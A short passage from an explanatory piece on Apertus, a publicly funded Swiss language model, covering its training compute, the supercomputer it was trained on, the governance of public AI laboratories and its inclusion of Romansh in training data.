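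Apertus is a working general-purpose model, but it is small by the standards of the frontier developers and was well behind the best commercial models when it appeared. Its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each piece of text), a little under two thirds of the EU's threshold for the most capable models. The Swiss centre's Alps supercomputer has over 10,000 of the advanced chips used for this work, which other scientists also use, while Musk's Colossus had 200,000.

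Public ownership removes the pressure to satisfy investors and gives voters some influence through the institutions that fund the work, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone asks voters about the goal. Switzerland often holds referendums, but it didn't hold one on Apertus. A government could also own a laboratory because it wanted to beat China to superintelligence, and it might run that laboratory less openly than a listed company would.

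A public laboratory that isn't racing to build the most powerful model can choose its work differently. Apertus's training data, for example, include Romansh, a Swiss language with roughly 60,000 speakers. That is too few to interest a company looking for a large market, but a model that serves them well remains just as useful if somebody else builds a more powerful one.
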